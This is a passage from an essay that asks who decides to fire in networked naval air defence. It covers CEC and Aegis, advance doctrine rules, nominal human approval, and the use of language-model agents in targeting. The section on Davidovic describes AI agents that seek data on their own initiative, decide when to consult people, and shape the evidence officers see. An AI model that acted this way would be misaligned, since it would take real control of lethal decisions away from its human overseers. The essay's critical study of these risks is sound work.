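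This reply is strong, but it makes the officer's position depend on knowing the right record. The philosopher Paul Humphreys has objected that some errors are so serious that they count against an algorithm's reliability however rare they are. Durán answers this objection in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025). Even if Durán is right about what "reliable" means, a captain can't treat every error alike, because one error would be shooting down an airliner.

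The overall frequency can also mislead. Suppose, to use invented figures, that software labels every track either civil or hostile and is right 99 per cent of the time about each kind. If the ships are following 200 civil aircraft and 2 attackers, the software will on average label 2 of the civil aircraft hostile, and it will nearly always label both attackers hostile. About half of the tracks labelled hostile will then be civil aircraft, although 99 per cent of all labels are correct. The officer needs to know how often a *hostile* label is right in airspace with this mix of traffic, and tests against drones on an empty range do not measure that.

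An officer who lacks it still decides, but with a mistaken idea of how good the evidence is. Nickel mentions President Truman, who kept a sign on his desk that read "The buck stops here". Truman said it meant that the president has to decide and can't leave that to anybody else. He was not claiming to know best. Likewise, a captain can refer questions about the track to the engineers and the other ships, but still has to decide whether to fire.

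### The crew whose radar it is

The people on the sensing platform complicate this view, because their radar may support a shot they did not order, at a target their own captain might have left alone. The tradition that Young invokes for the firing ship applies to them too, since she describes the officer in charge of a platform as controlling its sensors as well as its weapons.

How much say that gives them depends on how the radar is committed to the engagement. In the first of Young's four proposed stages of development, a person must assign the remote radar and commit it to the shot for an engagement that uses remote data. Later, ships broadcast requests for support and software secures the commitments. In the final stage, each ship's software assigns that ship's radar according to a calculation for the whole force, and the crew can override it. The 1994 equipment already automated part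 of this, since nobody on the other cruiser had to approve the faster updates.

A crew on a CEC ship agrees to this way of fighting mainly by joining the network, before anyone knows what the targets will be. Operators enter an established network with one command and leave it with another, and while they are connected, their measurements go to every other unit. Leaving would be a clumsy way to object to a single shot, because the ship would stop sending data to all the other units and stop receiving theirs.

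The battle group's commander may have settled the ship's role even earlier. *Tactical Decision Aid for CEC Engage on Remote* (Duhon, 2002) describes a planning program that treats each cruiser in turn as the shooter and every other cruiser as its source of data. Three cruisers make six such pairs, and eight, the most the program handles, make 56. For each pair, the program tests 10,201 points in a square 100 nautical miles across. At each point, it checks whether the provider's radar would hold a firm track on a low-flying missile, whether the provider's data would let the shooter aim its illuminating beam, and whether the interceptor's seeker could find the target and distinguish it from the background. The commander sees where shots would succeed and can move the ships, often farther apart than ships without CEC could go. A cruiser may therefore be on station largely so that another ship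 can fire using its data. The program does not assess whether anyone should take a shot that could work.

Members of the sensing crew take part in the decision, rather than only carrying it out, if they know about the shot, can withhold their support, and make some judgement about the target before giving it. It isn't enough that the shot would fail without them, since it would also fail without the sailors who keep the generators running. Suppose an officer on the firing ship asks for the radar, and an officer on the sensing platform looks at the track and agrees. That agreement is like a second signature on a cheque. If the radar speeds up automatically while its crew attends to something else, the crew has made no decision about that target.

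CEC, as its designers described it, is closer to the automatic case. However, the display from the 1994 engagement showed a solid line from the target to the ship that had ordered the shot and a dashed line to the ship supplying most of the data. A sensing crew could therefore learn that another ship was using its radar and object by radio if something looked wrong.

The automatic procedure keeps the decision on the firing ship, as the view requires, but some judgement is lost because nobody consults the people whose own radar holds the target. They may be the best placed to doubt the track.

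### When another ship makes the launch decision

Remote fire is much harder to reconcile with this view, because the launch decision is no longer made on the firing ship. Young places remote fire in the last and most automated of her four stages.

Someone who holds this view could revise it to say that an officer still decides, but on another ship, much as an admiral could always order a captain to open fire. The revision is reasonable, and the Pentagon's definitions allow it. But it means that the captain responsible for the ship's missiles may not be the person who chose to use them. The comparison with the admiral is also imperfect, because a captain had to hear the admiral's order and carry it out, whereas a remote launch command could go straight to the launcher.

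The other defence is to keep the captain's veto, which in Young's design may mean either approving a launch or overriding one. If the captain does nothing, the missile launches when the captain can only override, but not when the captain must approve.

If the captain must approve the shot, the view holds, but only because the other ship is then making a request. Young's second stage includes such requests, in which one ship asks others to engage a threat, and a captain who agrees to one has plainly decided to fire. If the captain can only override, somebody else has decided to fire. Letting the shot go ahead can also be a real decision, provided the captain knows about it and has time to consider it. A captain with a veto keeps authority over the ship, but one who was looking at another part of the display has not decided anything, and the missile is fired anyway.

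Young's paper also describes preferred shooter determination, which means choosing the best-placed ship from the whole force. Her table lists the launch decision in this arrangement as "force centric", neither local nor remote. The shared software picks the ship, and that ship's captain may still have to approve. If the captain refuses, a worse-placed ship probably takes the shot. Unlike in remote fire, where an officer on another ship may have chosen to launch, the captain here may be approving a choice that no officer on any ship has made.

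## The view that the decision is made in advance

Even if no officer on any ship chose the shooter, people may have chosen the rule for selecting it. On this view, people mainly decide before the target appears, when they draw up the rules of engagement (orders on when a force may shoot), plan the defence, test the weapons and enter the doctrine statements. The officer who later approves the launch only confirms that the situation is one already planned for.

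### Decisions before the target appears

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) argues that, in targeting generally, we should look for the human decision earlier than the launch. Ekelhof attended targeting courses and wargames and talked to more than fifty military practitioners. She describes NATO targeting as a six-phase cycle. Before the cycle starts, the council of NATO's member states decides that military action is necessary and approves broad sets of targets. The force commander turns the council's guidance into military objectives, and then into tasks. Staff analyse and vet possible targets, nominate some and rank them, and nobody matches a target to a weapon until the third phase. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of the work.

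Air defence can't follow this cycle step by step, because an incoming missile is not on any list, but it has something similar. In *Distributed Weapons Coordination Conceptual Framework*, the APL engineers Shafer, Phillippi and colleagues (2002) describe how an area air defence commander plans the defence with the other commanders. Each ship's crew then turns the agreed rules and assignments into doctrine for its own weapon system. During the fight, the software follows that doctrine to evaluate threats and assign weapons.

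The philosopher Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, uses Aegis to argue that human judgment need not come at the end. A commander can allow more autonomy against one type of threat and keep a person closer to the decision for another, depending on where the ship is and what it may meet. The ship then acts on the commander's intent, although the commander doesn't make every decision. (She is much less accepting of AI agents that merge battlefield data in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026).)

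Testing also settles part of the decision in advance. Davidovic imagines software that estimates whether an object is a legitimate target. In trials, operators wrongly distrust it whenever lights flash in one corner of the screen, so the developers remove the lights, and the operators then accept its correct answers. Each such change is sensible, but after enough of them the developers have arranged the display so that people will agree with the machine, and she doubts how much control those people still have.

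Ekelhof's account supports the advance view less than it seems to at first, because she finds people exercising control throughout the process, including late in it. The NATO doctrine she draws on is written guidance for people, unlike the if-then "doctrine statements" on a ship's console, and it includes the caution that it "requires judgment in application". Staff at each phase interpret what they receive from the phase before, and they can notice when it is vague or out of date, though they don't always do so. She quotes a caution in US Air Force doctrine that people absorbed in daily detail can slip into "blind target servicing". But once a crew has entered a doctrine statement, nobody interprets it, because the software applies the conditions exactly as typed.

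### From one ship's console to another's

A doctrine statement on a lone ship affects only that crew's weapons, but the identification rules entered by CEC's net control unit apply on every ship in the network. These rules can depend on speed, IFF replies and codes, and position relative to borders and airways. An operator on that unit can also enter engagement doctrine for the whole network and activate a coordination doctrine, which uses calculations about the whole force to produce engagement recommendations at each unit.

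Take an invented case with a carrier, a cruiser and a destroyer. On Monday an operator on the carrier, which is the net control unit, enters two rules that the staff have agreed:

- **Identification:** label an air track "unknown assumed enemy" if it is faster than 300 knots, below 10,000 feet, more than 5 miles outside any civil air corridor, and gives no IFF reply.
- **Coordination:** if a track with that label is on course to pass within 10 miles of the carrier, recommend an engagement to the ship that can intercept it soonest.

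CEC sends both rules to every unit. On Thursday night a radar aircraft detects an object 60 miles from the carrier, flying at 480 knots and 200 feet, 12 miles outside the nearest corridor. It doesn't answer an IFF query. The processors on all the ships find that all four conditions hold and apply the label at almost the same moment. The object is heading for the carrier at 8 miles a minute, so the coordination rule also applies. The software calculates that the cruiser could intercept it in 90 seconds and the destroyer in 130. A recommendation to fire appears on the cruiser's display, and the tactical action officer approves or rejects it.

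Nobody on the cruiser wrote either rule, labelled the track or chose the cruiser. The officer can call up the CEC display, which, according to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability*, shows the track's history and the doctrine that applies to it. The display could show which rule produced the label, but not what the rule's author intended.

The coordination rule in this example follows the 1995 design, but by 2002 the Navy was using a simpler one. Shafer and colleagues list CEC air defence as an example of "first launch", in which the first ship to fire broadcasts that it has done so and the others drop their plans to engage the same track, if there is still time. They also list several other ways to match ships to targets. Planners can give each ship its own engagement zone. One command unit can model what every ship can do and issue the orders. Or each ship can estimate how well it could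 make the shot and send that estimate to the others as a bid, and all the ships then run the same algorithm to compare the bids. APL developed such a bidding scheme between 1997 and 1999 for use against ballistic missiles, but CEC lost its place in that programme and the scheme never went into use.

These methods differ in how much people settle beforehand. A planner who draws up fixed zones has chosen which ship will fire at anything in a given area. With bidding, the designers have chosen a formula, and the choice of ship depends on the numbers at the time. With first launch, nobody has chosen the ship in advance, and a crew that acts quickly may fire before a better-placed crew does. So CEC, as Shafer and colleagues describe it, leaves officers more to decide on the day than its designers had planned in 1995.

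### Command instead of control

Several recent writers accept that people must do much of their deciding early, and propose ways to do it better.

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) at the US National Defense University, make the case most bluntly in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026). They argue that asking a person to approve a strike comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that narrow the choice. They also argue that requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive, so they would instead build a commander's preferences into the software as constraints and weights.

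They represent a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f). The low frequencies are slow-changing factors, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and the high frequencies are quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission, the acceptable risk and the conditions. Applying W(f) to A(f) gives S(f), what the system actually does. They don't show how to turn even one order into a weighting function, which is surely the hard part. On the cruiser, somebody would have to work out how much weight to give the risk of hitting an airliner against the risk of losing the carrier. Even this model does not leave everything to the advance decision. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, another statement of it, keeps mandatory checks by a person and warns that risk rises when human engagement weakens.

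In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command. They start from mission command, which many Western militaries profess to follow. In this approach, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them work out how. A machine would likewise receive the mission's purpose, the desired result and some limits, and would act on its own within those limits.

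Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through. They count this as mission command working as it should. That may be fair for a detour, but a commander can't usefully approve a missile launch after it has happened, and ships under attack may lose messages too.

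A doctrine statement is also not command in their sense, because it gives the software conditions without a purpose. A lieutenant who knows that the purpose is to protect the carrier without harming airliners can see when following a rule would defeat that purpose, but software that has only the four conditions can't. Davidovic describes Aegis doctrine as a translation of the commander's intent, but the software receives the order without the reasons for it. Hepworth and colleagues themselves give a qualified "yes and no" on whether commander's intent can apply to machines, and they accept that mutual trust can't.

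Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, had used the phrase earlier, but modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. Her "advance control directive" would govern an autonomous system when people can't intervene. It would record the types of mission it covers, the operating conditions, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each of the system's behaviours. Commanders would prepare by working with the system in simulation, slowing fast engagements down until they could reason through each decision. They would also have to plan for what the system should not do.

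Devitt bases this on three conditions for moral responsibility: commanders must decide freely, know the relevant circumstances and be capable of acting on their intent. Someone who signs a directive after receiving only part of the relevant information has not decided freely enough to be responsible for the result, much as a patient has not fully consented to treatment if the doctors left out the risks.

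This is probably the best version of the advance view, because it explains what would make an early decision a considered one. Typing four conditions into a console on a Monday falls far short of that. However, Devitt writes that there is a wealth of evidence that advance care directives, her medical model, fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and it is very hard to talk through enough of the possible cases. She replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they are able to plan for, and that the machine won't revise the decision. This helps with the ship's own behaviour, but planners can't restrict what flies towards it.

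The US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that asking whether a human is "in the loop" draws attention to the last step and away from design and testing. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker and ten sailors died. The Navy's first report blamed the crew, but safety investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli would therefore judge people and machines together, as one system. He defines control as generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". He does not require that a human be able to intervene at the last moment, because he thinks this requirement would be too narrow and would conflict with how countries already use such weapons. He adds that his arguments apply equally to missile defence.

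His test is easier to apply to a weapon with one commander than to a network. In the invented case, the person on the carrier who wrote the rule understands its purpose, and the officer on the cruiser can shape the outcome by refusing. If the test allows these to be two people who never speak to each other, it is weak. If it requires one person to be able to do both, many engagements under shared rules would fail it, unless the person who wrote the rule had explained it to the officers who would act on it.

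### A class of targets and one aircraft

A rule covers every track that meets its conditions, including some its author did not foresee. For example, an airliner could meet the conditions if it lost electrical power, and its transponder with it, and descended out of its corridor towards the carrier.

| Condition | Rule | Thursday's missile | Friday's airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | above 300 knots | 480 knots | 320 knots |
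| Altitude | below 10,000 feet | 200 feet | 9,000 feet |
| Distance outside corridor | more than 5 miles | 12 miles | 7 miles |
| IFF reply | none | none | none |

Both tracks get the same label, and if the airliner's course takes it within 10 miles of the carrier, the software recommends firing at it too. A person comparing the tracks would notice that 9,000 feet is a strange height for a sea-skimming missile, and that the airliner was on an airway a few minutes ago. The rule doesn't use this information because it only tests whether each number is past a threshold. Its author could add an exception for tracks that have recently left an airway, but an attacker could then fly along an airway first.

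Rules can also combine in ways that nobody chose. One person may have set loose thresholds in the identification rule because the label only prompted operators to look harder, while another may have written the coordination rule assuming that somebody had already looked. Each rule is reasonable, but together they lead the software to recommend a shot that neither person would have wanted. Every unit applies the same rules, so another ship's software won't give a different recommendation. Shafer and colleagues reasonably want this consistency, because ships with different rules may all fire at one attacker and leave another alone. But it also means that one person's oversight affects every ship in the network.

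Davidovic doubts there is a moral difference between picking out one target and describing several, provided the information is equally good. In her example, someone in enemy uniform approaches a friendly base with a rocket launcher. An operator could select that person as a target or set up an automatic defence to engage anyone who fits the description. She argues that what matters is which arrangement works better in practice.

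Her argument is convincing when the description leaves little room for doubt, as with ballistic missiles. Shafer and colleagues explain that an object is a threat if it follows a ballistic path above the atmosphere and will probably come down on something you care about. Aircraft and cruise missiles can turn, so they are more complicated to identify and their intent is much harder to infer, especially at long range. A commander who orders the engagement of anything on a ballistic path towards a port has come close to deciding about each missile. The person who wrote the four conditions has decided much less, because the officer on the cruiser may have information that the writer lacked, so the "equally good" in Davidovic's argument no longer holds.

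### Minefields and standing orders

A defender of the advance view can reply that setting a policy is itself deciding. An officer who lays a minefield has decided to sink ships that enter it, without knowing which ships they will be. A commander who orders sentries to fire on anyone cutting through the fence has also made a decision, and remains responsible for the order even if asleep when someone cuts through. People also feel responsible for results that come long after they act. In Devitt's example, someone who plants a garden feels responsible for the harvest six months later.

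The reply shows that people who write rules make real decisions and may have to answer for them, but not that they have decided to shoot at a particular aircraft. Both comparisons are also imperfect. A moored minefield stays in place, so its planners can choose where to lay it and warn neutral ships away. The area a warship defends moves with the ship, and the pilot of a damaged airliner may not know that a rule on a carrier treats silence, speed and low altitude as signs of an enemy.

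The sentry is a closer comparison, but a sentry can see that a person at the fence is a child and hold fire. Commanders rely on this judgment, so a standing order can be short. Whoever writes a doctrine statement can rely on such judgment only if an officer examines the track before launch.

The Navy requires a human action before firing, which complicates the view that the decision is made in advance. If the tactical action officer on the cruiser is free to reject the software's recommendation, the rule set on Monday determined only what the software would recommend on Thursday, and the officer still had to decide whether to fire. If the Navy expects the officer to approve whatever fits the rule, people did decide in advance, but only about a class of targets, and the approval does little to distinguish the system from what Directive 3000.09 would call an autonomous weapon.

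## The view that human approval has become nominal

Suppose the Navy does expect the cruiser's officer to approve whatever fits the rule. The officer still says yes, and the log still records it, but the yes changes very little. Someone who thinks naval air defence already works like this could set out the argument as follows:

1. A person decides to engage a target only if that person's judgment helps to explain why the force fired at this target and not at another, or at nothing.
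2. In air defence, three questions nearly settle the matter: what the object is, whether it is a threat, and which ship should fire.
3. In a network, software answers all three before the authorising officer sees a recommendation.
4. The officer has too little time and too little independent information to answer them again.
5. The officer therefore approves whatever the software puts forward, right or wrong.
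6. So the officer's judgment doesn't help to explain what the force fired at, and the officer gives permission without deciding.

The argument depends mainly on premise 5. A high approval rate doesn't show that approval is nominal, because an officer who has approved a hundred sound recommendations may have examined every one. The test is whether the officer would have rejected an unsound one. Premise 3 is only partly true of CEC, since by 2002 the Navy was leaving the choice of ship to whichever crew fired first. Premise 4 will hold in some engagements but not others, because an officer may have forty seconds to respond to a sea-skimming missile but seven minutes to respond to a lone aircraft.

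### Twenty-eight air defence systems

Bode and Watts (2021), two scholars of international relations, argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that human control over air defence has already become meaningless in some targeting decisions. They say that operators can't deliberate because the systems are too fast, complex and demanding, and that control has also come to mean less over time, as each upgrade hands another task to the machine and people get used to what remains. In their view, armed forces have been setting an unwritten norm of appropriate human control through these practices while diplomats debate a written one. Bode and Watts want a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the campaign group Drone Wars UK helped to publish their report.

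To trace the change, they compiled a catalogue of 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated between them. Eleven are short-range systems that serve as a last line of defence, 11 defend an area, and 6, including a version of Aegis, intercept ballistic missiles. They wanted examples from the leading developers of autonomous weapons and from every period since the 1970s. They also included systems that others had called unproblematic, such as the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, and systems that had shot down airliners. They described each system's upgrades and automated functions. As rough indicators of automation, they also recorded, where they could, how quickly the system can go from detecting a target to engaging it and how many targets it can track and engage at once.

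Five of the short-range systems reportedly respond in about six seconds. Russia's S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts ask how anyone could deliberate about a target and, if necessary, abort in six seconds.

Nobody could make a considered decision in six seconds, but that is how fast those systems work in automatic mode, when nobody has to approve anything. The figure is little evidence of how an officer considers a target sixty miles away. The sources are also thin in places. Bode and Watts relied on manufacturers' marketing, official fact sheets, think-tank reports and the press, and they call their entries indicative, not definitive. States keep their rules of engagement secret, and crews may leave a system's automatic functions switched off, as the US Navy does with Aegis. The catalogue is therefore decent evidence of the systems'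 capabilities but weak evidence of how crews use them.

Bode and Watts also use a scale of five levels of human control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, people deliberate about each target before an attack. At the second, they choose from a list that software suggests. At the third, the software picks the target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, a person has only a short time to veto the attack, and at the fifth, no person is involved. Bode and Watts argue that at machine speed, the required approval of the third level amounts to the brief veto of the fourth. The comparison is fair for an attentive officer with a few seconds to think. The two levels still differ for a distracted officer, because the missile launches by default only at the fourth.

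What people say about these weapons is better evidence for the norm. In 2014 a British minister told the House of Lords that a human authorises every release of weapons. The minister acknowledged that a few defensive systems such as Phalanx acquire their own targets, but treated the authorisation as enough. In 2020 even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome seem to stay within meaningful human control, because they work within tight limits, shoot at munitions and let a person override them. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), an American bill on human approval exempts missile defence and other systems that intercept incoming weapons. The article takes the exemption as an acknowledgement that some threats move too fast for a person to approve every engagement.

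But people may make this exception because an incoming missile has nobody aboard and will kill the crew if they wait. That would be a considered judgment about missiles rather than a decline in standards. The exception becomes a problem when it spreads to tracks that might be airliners. The historical comparison is also less clear than it looks. Bode and Watts begin with Second World War gunners, who kept enemy aircraft in their sights by hand. Those gunners had more control over the aim, but not necessarily better judgment about who was in the aircraft.

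### Five failures

The second half of the study examines five failures. Three were the shootdowns of the airliners Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines MH17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines PS752 in 2020. The other two were friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot system in 2003. Bode and Watts conclude from these cases that the operator's job has changed from controlling to supervising, and that the little that remains of it is impossibly complex. An operator may have almost nothing to do for hours, then only seconds to notice the one case in which the machine is wrong.

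They chose these cases because far more is public about what the operators did in them than in ordinary use. That is a good reason, since navies don't publish accounts of shots that went well or of recommendations an officer turned down. They also consider the cases representative of others, including Korean Air Lines 007 in 1983, although a Soviet fighter pilot shot down that airliner.

Failures can show that a human approval did not prevent a mistaken shot, but not how often approvals are nominal. In an invented example, software makes 1,000 recommendations to each of two fleets. In the first, 5 recommendations are wrong and the officers approve everything. In the second, 20 are wrong and the officers catch 15 of them. Each fleet fires 5 mistaken shots. Somebody who reads only the inquiries will find ten approvals of bad recommendations and none of the fifteen refusals, and so can't tell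 which fleet's officers were catching errors. To find out, a researcher would need records of refusals and near misses, or exercises with deliberate errors.

Even in one of the five cases, that of Iran Air 655, the captain of another American ship had the same radar data and held fire. Contrary to premise 6, the difference between the two captains helps explain why only one ship fired. This evidence doesn't refute the claim about norms, but it leaves that claim as a plausible reading of a few disasters.

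The study's practical conclusion doesn't depend on the norm. Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how the system selects targets and where it is known to go wrong, understand the situation around them, and can scrutinise what the machine proposes. An officer who met all three conditions would be a counterexample to premise 4.

### When an agent chooses the evidence

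Premise 1 comes close to the standard Davidovic uses in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it). She argues that human judgment must at least be among the first things we would mention if someone asked why an attack turned out as it did. Often we would mention the data, because intelligence analysis and data fusion (merging information from many sources) frequently determine which target a force hits. If software does that work in a way no person directed, a human at the end of the chain contributes little.

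She is concerned with agents built on large language models. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary words, plans steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, checks the results, and repeats until it has met the goal. She identifies four features that make these agents attractive for data fusion and also displace human judgment.

The first is initiative. When an agent's confidence in a possible target is low, it can send another drone to look, or try a different analysis, without consulting anyone. Older software prompts a person at thresholds that people set in advance, whereas an agent determines when to do so. Even if designers write a threshold into the agent's instructions, its language model has to interpret it.

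Interpretation also affects the evidence. An agent might compare a drone video showing four vehicles, a patrol's report of "a *small* convoy" and an intercepted request for fuel, and conclude that the mismatch between them is significant. This could be very useful, but a language model's output is partly random and its reasons are hard to trace, so an officer has trouble judging whether the conclusion is sound.

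An agent given the goal of maintaining air superiority over a sector could divide it into surveillance, threat identification and interception, and reorder these tasks when a new radar track appears. The weapon would then receive the agent's restatement of the commander's intent.

Finally, an agent has memory that it updates as it works. It might raise its estimate of a threat because a similar radar pattern came before an ambush in an earlier engagement. It could therefore treat two situations differently even though they look identical to an officer, and the officer couldn't easily tell whether the difference came from relevant information the officer lacked or from a mistake.

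Davidovic considers the objection that people exercise judgment earlier, when they build and test the agent. She accepts that human judgment need not enter at every step, but thinks that an agent which keeps revising its sub-goals puts too much distance between anyone's intent and the result. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She replies that it does too much too quickly for them to follow. Another AI system would have to supervise it, and people would then be judging whether that system was working properly, not whether the target was a truck or a school bus.

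The third objection is that a human still makes the final decision. In reply, she imagines that the police tell a prosecutor that the accused was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but don't mention a video that places the accused elsewhere. The prosecutor brings the charge. The main reason an innocent person was charged is what the police left out, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

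The analogy shows that a careful final decision can be empty if somebody else has chosen the evidence. It shows less about agents, because an ordinary filter can also leave out the video. It also depends on the prosecutor having no reason to ask for more. A prosecutor who had access to the whole case file and time to read it would share the blame.

### Advice at machine speed

Approval can become nominal even when the software only gives advice. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) extends the requirement of meaningful human control from autonomous weapons to decision-support systems, whose advice a person may accept, revise or reject. That person formally makes the final decision, but may have no real chance to exercise judgement.

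They distinguish two ways of running short of time. In nuclear early warning the shortage is inherent, since less than 30 minutes usually pass between launch and impact. Even a highly accurate AI system may sometimes raise a false alarm, and acting on one could be catastrophic. People would therefore have to check its warnings, which might use up all the extra time that some people hope AI will give leaders by detecting launches sooner.

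Commanders can also create a shortage of time for human review. Amoroso and colleagues cite press reports, based on anonymous sources, about Israeli software that suggested bombing targets in Gaza. One source said that output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Another described spending about 20 seconds on each target.

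They say decision-makers must be able to check whether the system's picture of the situation is correct, form a considered view of its recommendation, foresee the likely effects of acting on it, and filter its advice. To make this possible, they propose displays that slow down high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training that encourages scepticism.

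In naval air defence, time can be short because the missile is fast or because commanders press crews to decide quickly. A ship that first detects a 480-knot missile at 16 miles has two minutes to respond, while a networked aircraft that detects it at 60 miles gives the crew seven and a half. But the officer may need some of that extra time to decide whether to trust a track that the ship's own radar can't confirm. A commander who graded crews on how quickly they approved recommendations would also make time short, even for slow and distant tracks. Slowing the decision down could get a crew killed by a sea-skimming missile, but it would make sense for an ambiguous aircraft several minutes away.

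### How far this reaches CEC

Davidovic limits her conclusion to a subset of agents and doesn't discuss CEC. She contrasts agents with older software that works as a "structured, deterministic pipeline", and CEC's published design plainly fits that description.

| Feature | Davidovic's agents | Nearest equivalent in CEC |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | seek more data and decide when to consult a person | a remote radar updates a track faster once a ship orders an engagement |
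| Interpretation | make sense of reports, images and conflicting readings | software weights measurements by accuracy and tests tracks against typed conditions |
| Pursuit of goals | turn a commander's aim into sub-goals and reorder them | none; people enter the conditions |
| Memory | use past engagements to reinterpret new data | software keeps each track's history |

Because CEC's rules are fixed, an engineer can rerun the recorded data and find the step that went wrong. The public descriptions include nothing that resembles an agent, though they date mostly from 1995 to 2005 and newer software may work differently. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, similarly distinguishes the software long used in air defence from newer AI systems, which are "trained, not programmed" and can behave unpredictably in conditions unlike their training.

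Davidovic somewhat underrates the older software when she supposes that it would probably just display the reading from the sensor with the highest confidence, perhaps with a count of how many others agreed. CEC's composite tracks are already better than that, so the Navy has little need for a language model to locate aircraft. CEC is worst at identifying them, because it shares only radar and IFF data. A navy would be most tempted to use an agent for identification, since the agent could also read flight plans, radio transcripts and intelligence reports.

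Part of her argument applies to CEC as it stands, because the test about explanations can be applied to any software. If a rule typed on the carrier labels an airliner "unknown assumed enemy" and an officer on the cruiser approves the shot, an investigator would probably mention the rule first. That explanation includes human judgment, but it is the judgment of the rule's author. The decision still came from a person, though the cruiser's officer may have contributed very little to it.

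### Plans for agents in battle management

The Pentagon intends to go beyond fixed rules. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that lists seven priority projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop and experiment with AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with several regional commands, including Pacific Command, according to the press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*.

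Days after the strategy appeared, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced a $100 million prize for software that directs autonomous vehicles. Davidovic reports that the unit wanted people to command the vehicles in plain language and "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". Such software would replace programmed behaviours like a doctrine statement typed at a console.

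These documents are evidence of intentions and experiments, not of what is in service. Davidovic's main example is Lattice, a platform from the defence company Anduril that combines data from thousands of sensors and can recommend actions. She finds no public evidence that it is built around language-model agents. No public document appears to connect Agent Network with CEC or Aegis either.

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a US House body, held a hearing on decision-support systems, autonomous targeting tools and the possible erosion of meaningful human control, which it announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. Oliverio (2026) reported for Military Times, in *AI military targeting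 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. No Pentagon witness was listed and the notice does not mention air defence, so the hearing is better evidence of political concern than of how ships fight.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill, introduced in July, that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. This would directly counter premise 4. If such a rule applied to ships defending themselves, CEC might serve as that source. An agent could propose that a track is hostile, and the crew would then have to look at the radar measurements and IFF replies.

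### A narrowed choice

In response to such concerns, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI makes no lethal decisions, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies* (2026). David Deptula, a retired Air Force general quoted by the military news site Task & Purpose, draws a more useful distinction between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* attributes human control to the analysts who verify intelligence, the lawyers who review it and the commanders who make the final decision. That may describe a planned strike ashore, but a tactical action officer with two minutes to decide does not have a lawyer to review the track.

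A better reply, which doesn't depend on staff work, is that all choices are constrained but are still choices. A jury hears only the evidence that lawyers present and a judge admits, yet we say that the jury decides the verdict. On this reasoning, an officer who sees only what the software shows, but can say yes or no, also decides.

Jurors, however, hear from a second lawyer who argues the opposite, whereas the officer on the cruiser gets one recommendation with no opposing argument. With a modest change, the display could show the best evidence against the label beside it, for example that the aircraft was on an airway four minutes ago. This would help most with tracks slow enough to leave time to read the evidence.

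Removing the filtering software would make things worse, because an officer would have less information with which to judge each target. If six radars each measured 100 objects every four seconds, they would produce 150 measurements a second, which no one could turn into a picture of the sky by hand. Joseph Votel, another retired general quoted by Task & Purpose, similarly favours AI in target selection because it can go through large amounts of data much faster than people can.

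This is a much better argument for merging measurements than for adding labels and recommendations. Merged measurements show the officer where an aircraft is and has been. A label compresses that history into a few words, and a recommendation compresses it further into a proposal to fire. The officer could have the merged track without the label or the recommendation. A combat system might show the track and its history, wait for the officer to record a view, and only then display the label. That would take several more seconds, which a crew can usually spare for a lone aircraft at 60 miles but not for a missile that has just come over the horizon.

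## The view that the crew and its equipment decide together

Proposals like this one still aim to give a single officer a real decision. Another view drops that aim and holds that a warship's people, radars, software and displays fight as a unit, and that the unit as a whole decides to engage. Sailors already talk a little like this when they say the cruiser fired.

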